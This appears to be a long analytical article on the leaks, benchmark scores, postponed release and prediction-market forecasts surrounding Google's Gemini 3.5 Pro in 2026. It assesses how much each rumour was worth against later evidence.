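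Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch and announced a score of 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, about five points more than GPT-5.5 and ten more than Flash. Outside coding, the gap with Google was sometimes tiny. On MCP Atlas, Fable 5 scored 83.3%, according to Agentpedia, while Flash had scored 83.6%.

Customers had Fable 5 only briefly. By June 16 it was "not currently available for use", Artificial Analysis noted when it published the new version of its index. Anthropic had suspended access, and the US government had placed restrictions on the model. If Google had shipped 3.5 Pro in the second half of June, reviewers would have compared it with Fable 5's scores, even though customers would have been choosing between it and Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

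OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still unreleased in mid-June. The company had been showing it to the US government for some weeks, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Anyone who ranked 3.5 Pro against GPT-5.6 from experience in mid-June would therefore have needed private access to two unreleased models.

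### "A bit behind"

Pichai had conceded part of this before Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 came out. The day after Flash's release, he told Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, that Google's models were very capable in text, images, voice and reasoning. He thought Google was "a bit behind at this moment" in agentic coding, which involves tool use and long tasks (transcript of *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He said the gap was in long-running work by serious developers on complicated codebases, and that Google had been "very good" at producing the visible part of a website from a single request.

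Pichai's main explanation was that Google lacked the data on programmers' daily work that a popular coding product supplies. Anthropic had such data from Claude Code and its work with Cursor, a code editor. Pichai said Google "maybe quite didn't have the surface", meaning a product that enough programmers used. He said Antigravity, Google's coding service, was now filling that gap, with use inside the company doubling every week. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is 'A Bit Behind' On Agentic Coding* noted that his comments went further than anything in the keynote, and that Google had not said whether 3.5 Pro would close the gap in agentic coding.

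If missing data was the cause, Google's models should have been weakest at long work in large codebases and closer to their rivals elsewhere. Results on SWE-Bench Pro fit this fairly well. Flash improved on the previous Flash model by 18 points on Terminal-Bench and 22 on MCP Atlas, but by only 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Flash's size explains little of its low score there, because the larger 3.1 Pro scored no higher. The two companies ahead of Google on this test both had coding agents with many users.

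Other scores fit less well. Flash beat Opus 4.7 by ten points on Terminal-Bench when both used the same harness, despite the data Anthropic had from Claude Code. Flash also led on MCP Atlas and APEX-Agents-AA, although Pichai counted tool use among Google's weak areas. GPT-5.5 was well ahead of both Gemini models on visual puzzles and at finding passages in long texts, where records of programmers at work should help very little. Flash came tenth on Arena's web development ranking, which is close to the kind of coding Pichai said Google was good at. He may have been thinking of November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led that ranking.

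The data explanation is plausible for large codebases but explains little else. Even there, the scores can't confirm it, because a company that started late on coding or put fewer people on it would show the same pattern. The hosts asked Pichai whether Google's many other projects were drawing effort away from coding, and he said he didn't see it as a problem.

His second reason, which got less attention, was that each laboratory runs pre-training on its own schedule, so the lead changes depending on whose new model has just come out. That fits the previous six months fairly well, since Google had led the Intelligence Index in November and again in February. It also implies that Google needed a new base model to regain the lead.

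"A bit" understated Google's deficit even at the time, when it was nine points on SWE-Bench Pro. Pichai told the hosts that in this field "30 to 60 days look like 5 years", and twenty days later the deficit had grown to 25 points.

### What Flash could predict about Pro

Flash's scores were a useful guide to Pro if Google was applying the same post-training to an existing Pro model, but a poor one if Pro had a new base model. Google built 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Flash, and its model card refers readers to the older model's card for architecture and training data, so most of Flash's improvement probably came from post-training. Google published no comparable information about 3.5 Pro.

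Suppose the first case is right, and add the gains that Flash made over Gemini 3 Flash to the scores of 3.1 Pro:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1: 70.3 + 18.2 = 88.5%
- SWE-Bench Pro: 54.2 + 5.5 = 59.7%
- MCP Atlas: 78.2 + 21.6 = 99.8%
- ARC-AGI-2: 77.1 + 38.5 = 115.6%

The last result is impossible, and the one before it is close to absurd. The method greatly overestimates 3.5 Pro's gains because gains shrink as a score approaches 100%, and because 3.1 Pro, which came out two months after Gemini 3 Flash, may already have included some of the same improvements. Even so, the method's estimates put 3.5 Pro more than four points behind Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro and 20 behind Fable 5.

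The gap between earlier Pro and Flash models gives another estimate for 3.5 Pro. On Android Bench in May, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 42.0%. The same 18-point lead over 3.5 Flash would have put 3.5 Pro at 82%, well ahead of GPT-5.5. But the change of test software then raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 20 points, more than the whole gap. Google didn't include Gemini 3 Pro in the July list, so it's hard to know how much of its lead was real.

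Pro seemed likely to beat Flash on factual knowledge and hard academic questions, because 3.1 Pro already did, and to keep most of Flash's progress on professional work. Nothing in Flash's results suggested that Pro would lead in repairing large codebases, which was the job Google most needed it to do well.

Flash's scores could not show how a particular checkpoint of Pro was performing in June. Pichai said Google could fix regressions in Flash "pretty quickly" through post-training. If the same was true of Pro, a checkpoint from early June could have been noticeably worse than one from late June.

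## The June leak and what it showed

On June 11, 2026, the technology site Geeky Gadgets reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had leaked and that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The report retells claims from a YouTube channel, Universe of AI, and contains no scores, though at least one later article called this a leak of benchmark data. The claim that the model was weak at coding was probably right, but anyone could have guessed it from the published scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

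### What Geeky Gadgets reported

Geeky Gadgets wrote that 3.5 Pro was weaker than both rivals at advanced reasoning, coding and long tasks. It credited the model with better vision, understanding of combined text and images, and drawing in SVG, an image format written as code. It also reported stricter content filters and expected the model to cost more than its competitors.

The article attributes the weaknesses to "initial testing" without naming the tester, the tasks, the checkpoint or the results. It doesn't refer to any Google document. It credits Universe of AI but doesn't name a video, so readers can't easily check whether the channel showed more than the article reported. Yet the page's description, the short text that search engines can display, mentions "leaked benchmarks".

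Other articles from June do contain numbers for 3.5 Pro, but the numbers are forecasts. FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), first published on June 18, predicted 49.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, 83.8% on Terminal-Bench and 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A day later, Anup Karanjkar's blog post *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) put the model in a table beside released rivals, with a score of "Expected >50" on Humanity's Last Exam. Karanjkar wrote that official benchmark numbers were not yet available. (He also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a context window of 500,000 tokens in one paragraph and 2 million in another, both wrong.)

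Less than four weeks after the June report, 卜 (2026) wrote in *谷歌要放大招?*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that leaked benchmark data had shown 3.5 Pro to be weak in reasoning, coding and long tasks, and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overall. The June report had listed the same weaknesses and rivals in the same order, and neither gave any figures. The article probably retold the June report and made its claims sound more solid by attributing them to benchmark data.

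### How could anyone have compared it with GPT-5.6?

OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 on June 11. It began a limited preview on June 26 and released the model to the general public on July 9, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Outsiders knew little about GPT-5.6 before then. Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026) traced the rumours to an entry that briefly appeared in the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to a betting market that in mid-May put the chance of the model's release by June 30 at 80–89%. Eight days after the leak report, Karanjkar still described GPT-5.6 as a release candidate known from those logs.

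It seems most likely that someone assumed OpenAI's next model would be better. A large customer might conceivably have been testing both models in private, but Geeky Gadgets didn't say its source had such access, which would have been the most remarkable detail in the article.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and switched it off for all customers on June 12. The leak report appeared in the few days when anybody could have tried the model, so the comparison was at least feasible for a tester who also had access to 3.5 Pro.

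However, someone could have written the sentence without testing 3.5 Pro. Anthropic had announced that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's earlier models grew as tasks got longer and more complex. Google's newest released model was about 25 points behind Fable 5 at repairing real software. Someone who knew only these two facts would have predicted that 3.5 Pro trailed Fable 5 in coding and long tasks.

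### A weakness that may belong to a different comparison

In the report's most technical and strangest claim, Geeky Gadgets wrote that 3.5 Pro's "limitations in bidirectional processing and code infilling" made it less useful to developers. Infilling means writing the missing middle of a text, such as the code between a function's first and last lines.

The day before, Google had released DiffusionGemma, a small experimental model designed partly for this. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) explains that most language models write one token at a time from left to right, so a token can depend only on what comes before it. DiffusionGemma instead starts with a block of 256 random placeholder tokens and revises it over several passes, keeping the tokens that look right and using them to work out the others. Each token can therefore depend on all the others, including later ones.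 Google calls this bidirectional attention and lists in-line editing and code infilling among the tasks where it helps.

Geeky Gadgets covered DiffusionGemma in the same article and listed inline editing and code infilling among its features. So the supposed fault of 3.5 Pro looks like a general weakness of ordinary language models, described to contrast them with Google's new diffusion model. That contrast may have been misreported as a test result somewhere between Google's post, the video and the article. This is an inference from the wording and the dates, and it could be wrong.

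Even if someone observed the weakness, it would be a poor reason to rank 3.5 Pro behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. As far as outsiders know, those models also write from left to right. Models that write this way can fill gaps quite well when they get the text on both sides first. A tester who had used 3.5 Pro for coding would probably have complained about something else.

### The price and the drawings

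The expectation of a high price may also have come from a rumour. Five days earlier, Tech Times had published its estimate of $15 and $60, which was above Fable 5's price and far above the $5 and $30 that OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) later gave for the largest GPT-5.6 model. By July 6, 卜 was citing Geeky Gadgets for the opposite claim, that Google wanted to position 3.5 Pro as good value for cost-conscious businesses. Google had announced no price in the meantime.

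The praise for SVG drawing is better supported, because several people published pictures that others could look at. On July 7, IT之家 described a screenshot, supposedly from Arena, in which 3.5 Pro drew a minimalist card reader better than Fable 5 did. 卜 collected similar posts from developers, one of whom got a drawing that closely resembled Logan Kilpatrick, a well-known Google manager. These examples are not measurements, and nobody outside Google could confirm that the model in the screenshot was 3.5 Pro.

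Almost every leak about Gemini includes praise for its SVG drawing. In February, TestingCatalog's *A new Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint spotted in A/B testing* (2026) reported excellent user interfaces and precise SVG images from an unreleased model in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Google may be good at this, but it is also the easiest thing to test quickly, because the prompt fits in one line and the result fits in a screenshot. Three hours of repairs to a large codebase can't be shown that way, so leaks of this kind contain very little about the work on which Google was furthest behind.

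### Snow Bunny

Five months before the June report, leaks had suggested the opposite. In late January, a blogger named Pankaj Kumar posted screenshots and logs from an unreleased Google model code-named Snow Bunny. According to *Google Gemini 3.5(Snow Bunny) Leaked* (Anna, 2026), an article for the model reseller CometAPI, the model wrote a working 3,000-line emulator of the Nintendo Game Boy from a single prompt, and the code needed only minor fixes by hand.

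Ullah, a writer for the site AIgazine, called the model "Gemini 3.5 Pro" and said it scored about 80% on unnamed "tough reasoning tests". The figure comes from Hieroglyph, a test of lateral reasoning in which the model has to work out an answer from incomplete clues. AIgazine reported elsewhere that two versions of Snow Bunny had each solved 16 of the test's 20 questions, while the next-best models solved between 9 and 11. A commentator who goes by Leo maintains the test and posted the results.

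Snow Bunny's 80% came with a named test, a named tester and a count of correct answers, all of which the June report lacked, but it was still weak evidence. With 20 questions, each answer is worth five points, and a model that scores 80% could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%. AIgazine had published an earlier chart of Leo's results in which OpenAI's o3-Pro scored 45% and o3-High scored 5%, a strange gap for two such similar models. Anna gave Snow Bunny's range as 80–88%, but 88% of 20 questions is 17.6, so that figure must be an average over several runs or a mistake.

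Anna's second benchmark shows even less. Snow Bunny supposedly scored over 90% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, but Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 91.9% in November. Snow Bunny appeared to lead only because the comparison table used an estimate of 85% for GPT-5.2, lower than the 88.1% that Google's launch chart gave the older GPT-5.1. The article also displays some code for the Game Boy emulator, but Snow Bunny did not write it. According to a note, the code is a "representative excerpt" of the kind of thing the model writes.

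Snow Bunny's identity was unclear. Cognitive Notes (2026), a set of notes on a January video, described it as either Gemini 3.5 or the final version of Gemini 3 Pro, but its speed of 218 tokens per second would suit a Flash model. The two predictions in Anna's article that readers could later check were both wrong. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February instead of Gemini 3.5, and 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens instead of $0.50. The supposedly leaked $0.50 price was what Google already charged for Gemini 3 Flash.

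Geeky Gadgets covered this leak too, by retelling a video from another YouTube channel, WorldofAI. Its article called the model "a monumental leap forward" and praised its coding. In June the site also retold a YouTube video, and called "Gemini 3.5 Pro" disappointing at coding. The site may have accurately reported what two different channels thought of two different checkpoints, but in that case neither article was much of a guide to the product Google would sell.

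### Cappuccino

The next code name, Cappuccino, appeared on May 15, four days before I/O, when the Chinese outlets 36Kr and Xinzhiyuan reported on a checkpoint of that name. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* (2026) summarises their article, which was based on screenshots from developers, anonymous tests and posts by known leakers. People had been calling the next model Gemini 3.2 until a few hours before the report.

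The claims were more modest than in January. The new Gemini was supposed to be roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of the software company Abacus.AI, thought a model called 3.2 Flash was close to GPT-5.5 in coding and reasoning at a much lower price. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* sensibly called the story a "strong signal" with "weak confirmation".

Reddy's claim was moderately accurate if it described the model Google released as 3.5 Flash. Flash scored close to GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam but well below it on visual puzzles. These results don't show whether the rumour about Cappuccino was true, because that rumour concerned a Pro model.

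### How unreleased models reach the public

Most of these stories begin on Arena, where users vote blind, or in AI Studio, which sometimes gives a user two answers to choose from, one of them from a new checkpoint. *The Sugar Loaf Test*, from the newsletter Generative History, mentions its author's "chance encounters" with an early version of Gemini 3 on both sites.

The name shown on Arena doesn't always identify the model. mejba.me described a period when visitors who drew "gemini-3-flash" sometimes got the model Google had released in December and sometimes a noticeably better one. Google's changelog didn't mention a change. Users had noticed the difference from the quality of the answers, and testers on Chinese forums spent a week comparing outputs. They may well have been right that Google had swapped the model, but a headline about 3.5 Pro also depends on guesses about the model's generation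 and tier, and about whether Google will release it at all.

People also share the best results. Suppose 200 people each give an unknown model one drawing task, and one drawing in twenty is spectacular. About ten spectacular drawings will circulate on social media, along with very few of the 190 ordinary ones. Someone who sees only the ten will think the model is extraordinary. After a widely praised leak, disappointment can spread the same way.

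A checkpoint can be better or worse than the final model. More post-training may fix a weakness in coding or cause a new one. Safety training may make the model refuse more requests. A company can also cut the amount of reasoning per answer to save money once millions of people use the model.

### A leak that held up

The leak of the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* came with better evidence. On November 18, 2025, hours before Google launched the model, an X user posted a screenshot of the card and links to the file on Google's server and to an archived copy. BGR said in *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) that the document appeared genuine, but that Google could still change the scores before the release.

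In *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, Kellogg (2025) transcribed the card's results on twenty benchmarks. Kellogg later added the chart from Google's official launch to the thread. The chart covers three of the twenty benchmarks.

| Test | Source | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Leaked card | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
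| | Official chart | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Leaked card | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| | Official chart | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Leaked card | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| | Official chart | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |

All twelve numbers match. A reader could have trusted the card even before the launch, mainly because the file was on Google's server. A forger can make a convincing table in a few minutes but can't easily put it there. The card also named the harness for Terminal-Bench and specified a single attempt for SWE-Bench Verified, the kind of detail that Google (2026) gives in its method notes for 3.5 Flash. It also included a result where Gemini 3 Pro trailed a competitor, scoring 76.2% on SWE-Bench Verified against 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

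The match proves that the document was authentic, but not that the model was good, because Google had chosen the tests and the rival models. Kellogg told readers to look at what such a table leaves out, and noticed that OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 Pro was missing. Google's launch chart did include GPT-5 Pro, which scored 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. That reduced Gemini's lead over OpenAI on the test from eleven points to seven.

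### The leaked claims and what became of them

Google had not released 3.5 Pro by early September, so nobody could check the June claims against the finished model. The evidence in the last column is therefore mostly indirect.

| Leaked claim | Source | Rival named | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Pro is behind in reasoning | Geeky Gadgets, June | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | 卜 repeated it in July without scores |
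| It is behind in coding | Geeky Gadgets, June | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | Press reports in July of disappointing coding support the weakness, not the exact ranking |
| It is behind in long tasks | Geeky Gadgets, June | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | 卜 repeated it in July without scores |
| It is poor at bidirectional processing and infilling | Geeky Gadgets, June | None | None; possibly a mix-up involving DiffusionGemma |
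| It has better vision and SVG drawing | Geeky Gadgets, June | None | Unverified drawings in July, one of them better than Fable 5's |
| It has stricter content filters | Geeky Gadgets, June | None | None |
| It will cost more than its competitors | Geeky Gadgets, June | Competitors in general | No price from Google; Geeky Gadgets reported the opposite by July, according to 卜 |
| Snow Bunny scores 80% on Hieroglyph | Leo, January | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing links it to a released model |
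| Snow Bunny writes 3,000 lines from one prompt | Pankaj Kumar, January | None | Videos of similar feats, but no measured test |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash will cost $0.50 for input | Anna, January | None | Wrong; it cost $1.50 |
| The new Gemini is about as good as GPT-5.5 | 36Kr and Xinzhiyuan, May | GPT-5.5 | 3.5 Flash came close on some tests; no scores for Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro scores 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam | Model card, November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Correct |
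| Gemini 3 Pro scores 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 | Model card, November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Correct |

### How much the report should have counted

A careful reader should have changed their mind very little on June 11. Given Flash's scores, it was already reasonable to think there was an 80% chance that 3.5 Pro would be worse at coding than Fable 5. Websites publish a lot of leaks, flattering and unflattering, so an article like this one might be only one and a half times as likely to appear if the model really was worse than if it wasn't. That would raise the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, and the reader's estimate from 80% to about 86%.

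A document like the November card might be a hundred times more likely to appear if its contents were true than if they were false. It would raise the same reader's confidence from 80% to more than 99%. The exact figures are invented, but the two kinds of evidence do differ in strength, because one is much harder to produce without knowing anything about the model.

A week later, FutureSearch forecast that 3.5 Pro would place slightly behind Fable 5 on an index of about forty benchmarks, and judged that Google was six to nine months behind the leaders in language models. FutureSearch didn't mention the leak but reached much the same ranking from public information, which suggests that the leak added little.

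The leak gave readers little reason to change their view of whether Gemini 3.5 Pro was better than GPT-5.6, since there is no sign that anyone had compared the two models. The claim about infilling was, if anything, a reason to trust the rest of the leak less.

The coding claim looked more credible a month later, when 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google was taking extra time to improve the model's coding. Universe of AI may have had a real source, or it may have made an obvious guess that turned out to be right. The article doesn't contain enough detail to show which.

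There is no evidence that the leak caused the delay. When FutureSearch reviewed its failed forecast in August, it blamed the model's coding performance and did not mention the June report. Google would also have known how its own model was performing without a YouTube channel's report. If 3.5 Pro was weak at coding in early June, that could explain both the unflattering leak and the late release. Bad publicity might conceivably have made Google more cautious about releasing the model, but Fable 5's scores, which Anthropic had published two days before the leak, were a much stronger reason to hesitate.

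## The postponement from June to July

On June 24, 2026, Business Insider reported that Google had moved its target for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro from June to July. An unnamed source gave the new date and said the reason for the delay was that Google wanted more feedback from early testers. Within two days, a headline attributed this explanation to Google itself. Google also missed the July target, and most forecasts of the release date were far too early.

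### What the source said

The Chinese site IT之家 retold the story in *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), which appeared early on June 25 in China, when it was still June 24 in the United States. According to the source, Google wanted time to adjust the model and collect feedback from early testers, especially more examples of real business use. Some testers already had 3.5 Pro through Antigravity and Arena.

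The source also said that Google had applied feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash to Pro, including the complaint that Flash used up tokens too fast. The complaint was fair, since Flash had used almost five times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's own Android test. If Pro had used as many tokens as Flash, the same job would have cost about four times as much on Pro, at the previous generation's ratio of prices.

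This gives some support to the theory Business Insider's columnist proposed in May, that Google was holding Pro back to improve it with data from Flash users. But it also comes from Business Insider, and "feedback" is vague. Google may have trained Pro on records of programmers' sessions, or its engineers may just have worked through a list of complaints.

The story is also better evidence of outside testing than the earlier claims of a preview for Vertex AI customers, which had no named source. It doesn't confirm those claims, because its source mentioned different services. Some of the people who tried Pro on Arena may not have known which model they were using, and Google would have learned little about business use from their votes on single answers. If Google wanted to learn about business use, Antigravity must have been more useful than Arena.

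The explanation was probably true, though perhaps incomplete. Any company would want more feedback before launching a flagship, but "we are collecting feedback" can also be a polite way to say that a model isn't good enough yet. Bloomberg later reported that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, which goes well beyond small adjustments. The source may not have known about this or may have chosen to omit it. IT之家 mentioned coding only as background, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead of Google in this first mainstream business use of AI.

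### Who gave the reason

IT之家 attributed the explanation to the source and quoted nobody at Google. The June deadline then passed "with no update on when to expect it", 9to5Google wrote in July.

*The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026), which Google published on July 1, doesn't mention 3.5 Pro or a delay. Two of its nineteen items are about Gemini 3.5 products (a speech translator and a feature that lets Flash operate a computer). The omission isn't especially suspicious, since companies fill such posts with things they have released.

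They could easily have believed that one existed. On June 26, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026) ran a headline in Malayalam that means roughly "Gemini 3.5 Pro will be late; it's for greater excellence, says Google". The article's summary was more carefully worded, calling the postponement "news" without saying that Google had announced it.

Other retellings changed the reason for the delay. The Chinese news site 环球网 claimed in its headline, *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026), that Google postponed the model to fix its token consumption. The source had mentioned tokens only as an example of the feedback on Flash. The article's opening paragraph correctly gave the reason as collecting feedback and improving the model.

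By July 6, the complaint about Flash was being reported as a defect of Pro. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 6 2026* (2026) reported that early business testers had found Pro used far more tokens than expected on long agentic tasks. It listed token use, coding and long-task reasoning as three engineering problems behind the delay, and credited Business Insider and a site called Tech-Insider. In IT之家's account, Business Insider's source did not name any defect in Pro. The unverified leak of June 11 had mentioned both coding and long tasks, so the blog may have combined two stories, although Tech-Insider could have had its own information.

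Business Insider had reported July as a target, but Enterprise DNA (2026), which advises companies on data and AI, treated it as a firm date. It told its readers that this was "a defined, short delay, not a shelving" and that they should expect three comparable frontier models on the market by July. Google missed that date, so Enterprise DNA's advice was wrong. Business Insider's report may still have been accurate, since Google could have been aiming for July.

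Madhyamam's summary said that Google had postponed the model "again", which is right only if its absence from the May conference counts as a delay. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*, citing Bloomberg, reported that people had "widely expected" 3.5 Pro at the conference, but Google had not promised the model for May. By the end of June, Google had missed two expected release dates, only one of which it had set itself.

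### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

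For nineteen days, nobody could buy the strongest coding model. FutureSearch wrote on June 18 that the best models available were GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and it expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to be about as good or slightly better. If that forecast was right, a release in the second half of June would have put Google at or near the top of the models customers could buy, where it had not been since the spring.

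The withdrawal of Fable 5 could have made Google either more willing to delay or more eager to release. Customers couldn't leave Gemini for a model that nobody was selling, but Google could have signed up programmers while Anthropic's best product was unavailable. Without evidence from inside Google, there is no way to tell which consideration weighed more, or whether either mattered. In hindsight the timing was bad for Google, because Fable 5 came back on July 1 and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Outsiders could hardly have predicted either date on June 24.

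The government could also have delayed Google more directly. If Google had given it 3.5 Pro in mid-June for the full 30 days, a June release would have become a mid-July release even if nothing was wrong with the model. At the time, FutureSearch's main worry about its forecast was that "all the Fable drama" would lead to a safety hold and push the release into August.

However, IT之家's account of the Business Insider story doesn't mention the government. Later reports of talks between Google and officials about 3.5 Pro make the explanation more plausible, but they don't show that officials ordered Google to wait. In August, FutureSearch dropped the explanation and blamed the model's coding instead. In June, the withdrawal and the postponement happened within two weeks of each other, which is weak evidence that one caused the other.

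### What the prediction markets expected

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 87 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 87%.

On June 13, Polymarket's *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released by...?* (2026) put the chance of a release by June 30 at close to 88%, and by July 31 at 97%. A companion market on the exact day, *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released on...?*, gave a 12% chance of no release in June. Its most likely days were June 30, at 25%, and June 23, at 23%.

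In both markets, any new model with "Pro" in its name would count, not only Gemini 3.5 Pro, and so would a public preview. Promoting the existing Gemini 3.1 Pro from preview to general availability might also have counted. The traders' estimate for 3.5 Pro alone should have been somewhat lower than 87%. They were wrong even under these broad rules, since Google released no new Pro model in June or July and still listed 3.1 Pro under a preview name in October.

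The prices also show how long traders expected a delay to last. Traders saw a 13% chance that Google would miss June and a 3% chance that it would miss July too. So if Google missed June, they thought it had about a 77% chance (10 in 13) of releasing a Pro model by the end of July. This was arguably the bigger mistake, because missing a date is a sign that something has gone wrong, and a problem that nobody outside the company understands can easily take more than a month to fix.

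In mid-June, FindSkill gave a much lower figure, writing that prediction markets put the odds of a release by June 30 at "roughly 50–55%", but it didn't name a market. Polymarket's price may have fallen in the days after June 13, or the figure may have come from another contract. One older contract, whose rules appear in Accrue's *Gemini 3.5 released by...?*, depended only on whether a product named Gemini 3.5 would be out by June 30. Flash arguably met that condition on May 19, so a price from that market wouldn't show the odds of Pro's release.

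Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released* recorded that by July 1, traders gave a release by the end of that day a 2% chance. The price of that contract had bounced between 1 and 22 cents on June 29 and 30, after Business Insider's report. These swings are weak evidence, because people had traded only $658 on the contract since it opened, and Orrery warned that small orders could move the price. Of the July dates Orrery listed, traders now favoured July 17, at 33%.

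### FutureSearch's forecast

On June 18, FutureSearch published separate forecasts for the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro and its Deep Think mode. Its best guess for 3.5 Pro was July 1, with an 80% chance of a release between June 23 and August 6. For Deep Think, it was July 11, with an 80% chance of a release between June 24 and September 7. FutureSearch would count 3.5 Pro as released only when anyone could use it in the Gemini app and through Google's standard services for developers, and a preview would not count.

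The forecaster reasoned that Google's full public releases had usually come a couple of weeks after the announcement on stage, so they took Pichai's "next month" and added a little time. In August, FutureSearch graded the forecast a miss, explaining that this method works when the only work left is preparing the release, but not when the model itself needs to improve. The original article had noted that Google was notorious for announcing products at I/O and shipping them the next year, or never. The forecaster, who had worked at Google for eight years, admitted ignoring this when setting the interval.

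The same article gave 3.5 Pro a 44% chance of a 2-million-token context window and a 52% chance of 1 million. FutureSearch wrongly believed that Google had "teased" the larger window, a claim that grew out of other websites' guesses. Even so, it thought the smaller one more likely because, by its account, Google had promised 2 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro and delivered 1 million. That caution was sensible when other sites were calling the larger window confirmed. FutureSearch also forecast prices of $4.33 per million input tokens and $24.33 per million output tokens, far below the rumoured $15 and $60. Nobody can check these forecasts unless Google releases the model.

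The Brier score is one way to compare the forecasts of dates. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. None of the events in the table happened. The figures for FutureSearch come from its dates and assume a 10% chance on each side of its 80% intervals.

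| Forecast | Made | What it refers to | Chance given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by June 30 | June 13 | Any new Pro model, previews included | 87% | 0.76 |
| Polymarket, by July 31 | June 13 | Any new Pro model, previews included | 97% | 0.94 |
| FindSkill, by June 30 | Mid-June | Gemini 3.5 Pro, from unnamed markets | 50–55% | 0.25–0.30 |
| FutureSearch, by July 1 | June 18 | Gemini 3.5 Pro, open to everyone | 50% | 0.25 |
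| FutureSearch, by August 6 | June 18 | Gemini 3.5 Pro, open to everyone | 90% | 0.81 |
| FutureSearch, by July 11 | June 18 | Deep Think for 3.5 Pro | 50% | 0.25 |
| Orrery, on July 17 | July 1 | Any new Pro model, previews included | 33% | 0.11 |

FutureSearch did better than Polymarket, partly because it had set a stricter test, which made a late date more likely. One launch can't show who forecasts well in general, since events with an 87% chance should fail to happen about one time in eight. The score for July 17 looks good mainly because it is hard to be very wrong about a single day.

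On August 7, FutureSearch moved its best guess for 3.5 Pro's release date to September 20, with an 80% interval from August 16 to December 15, and its guess for Deep Think's to October 25. A day later, in *When will Google DeepMind make Gemini 3.5 Deep Think mode publicly available* (2026), it moved its Deep Think guess again, to early November. It also warned that Google might go straight to a Gemini 4 or 3.6 Pro and never release anything called 3.5 Deep Think. Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on September 3, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 in October.

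## The reported July 17 launch that did not happen

In the first week of July 2026, websites began to report that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro on July 17, a date Google had not announced. Within days a business site wrote that Google had confirmed it, and on July 16 social media posts promised the model within 48 hours. Then nocode.tech, a site for people who build software without programming, described the launch as having happened, although it had not. The rumour also included an explanation for the delay, that Google had scrapped the model and rebuilt it from scratch, which some websites kept repeating after July 17.

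### Where the date came from

The earliest trace of the July 17 date is from July 1, when prediction-market traders gave it a 33% chance. Three days later, mejba.me explained that somebody had spotted identifiers for the model on Google Cloud's servers, and that traders had bet on July 17 because of the sighting. By then they gave the date a chance of more than 60%. The blogger called this "a crowd guessing based on a filename".

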